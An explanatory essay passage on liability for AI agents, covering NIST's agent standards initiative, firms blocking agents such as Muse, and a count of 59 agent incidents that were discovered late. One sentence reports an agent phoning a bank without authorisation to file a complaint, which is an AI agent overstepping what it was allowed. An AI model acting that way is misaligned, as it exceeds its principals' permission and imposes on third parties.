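Official standards may eventually help courts decide what counts as reasonable care. In 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on topics including agent security and identity. NIST's standards are generally voluntary for private companies, so the initiative doesn't itself make anyone liable.

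Some businesses are already blocking AI agents. ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon has blocked Muse from its website as "unauthorized AI". Vogel reports that the head of Schwab, a US brokerage, said it was blocking unauthorised agents, and that JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, refused to admit unvetted ones. Financial institutions reported one case in which an agent had phoned a bank, without authorisation, to file a complaint. David Sacks, a White House adviser, replied that customers had shared their data willingly and that these were not cyberattacks. Both positions can be right, because Nora can give her assistant permission to act for her without obliging her bank to deal with it.

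Late discovery makes all of this harder. Vogel cites a public record of 59 agent incidents since July 2025. The median incident took 70 days to be discovered, and security controls detected only 11 of the 59. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have destroyed its evidence in more than half of these cases before anyone knew to ask for it. A canary wouldn't help either if the agent had already stopped running. Keeping logs longer would help victims, but it would also mean storing more about Imran and everyone else whose messages the agents had read.
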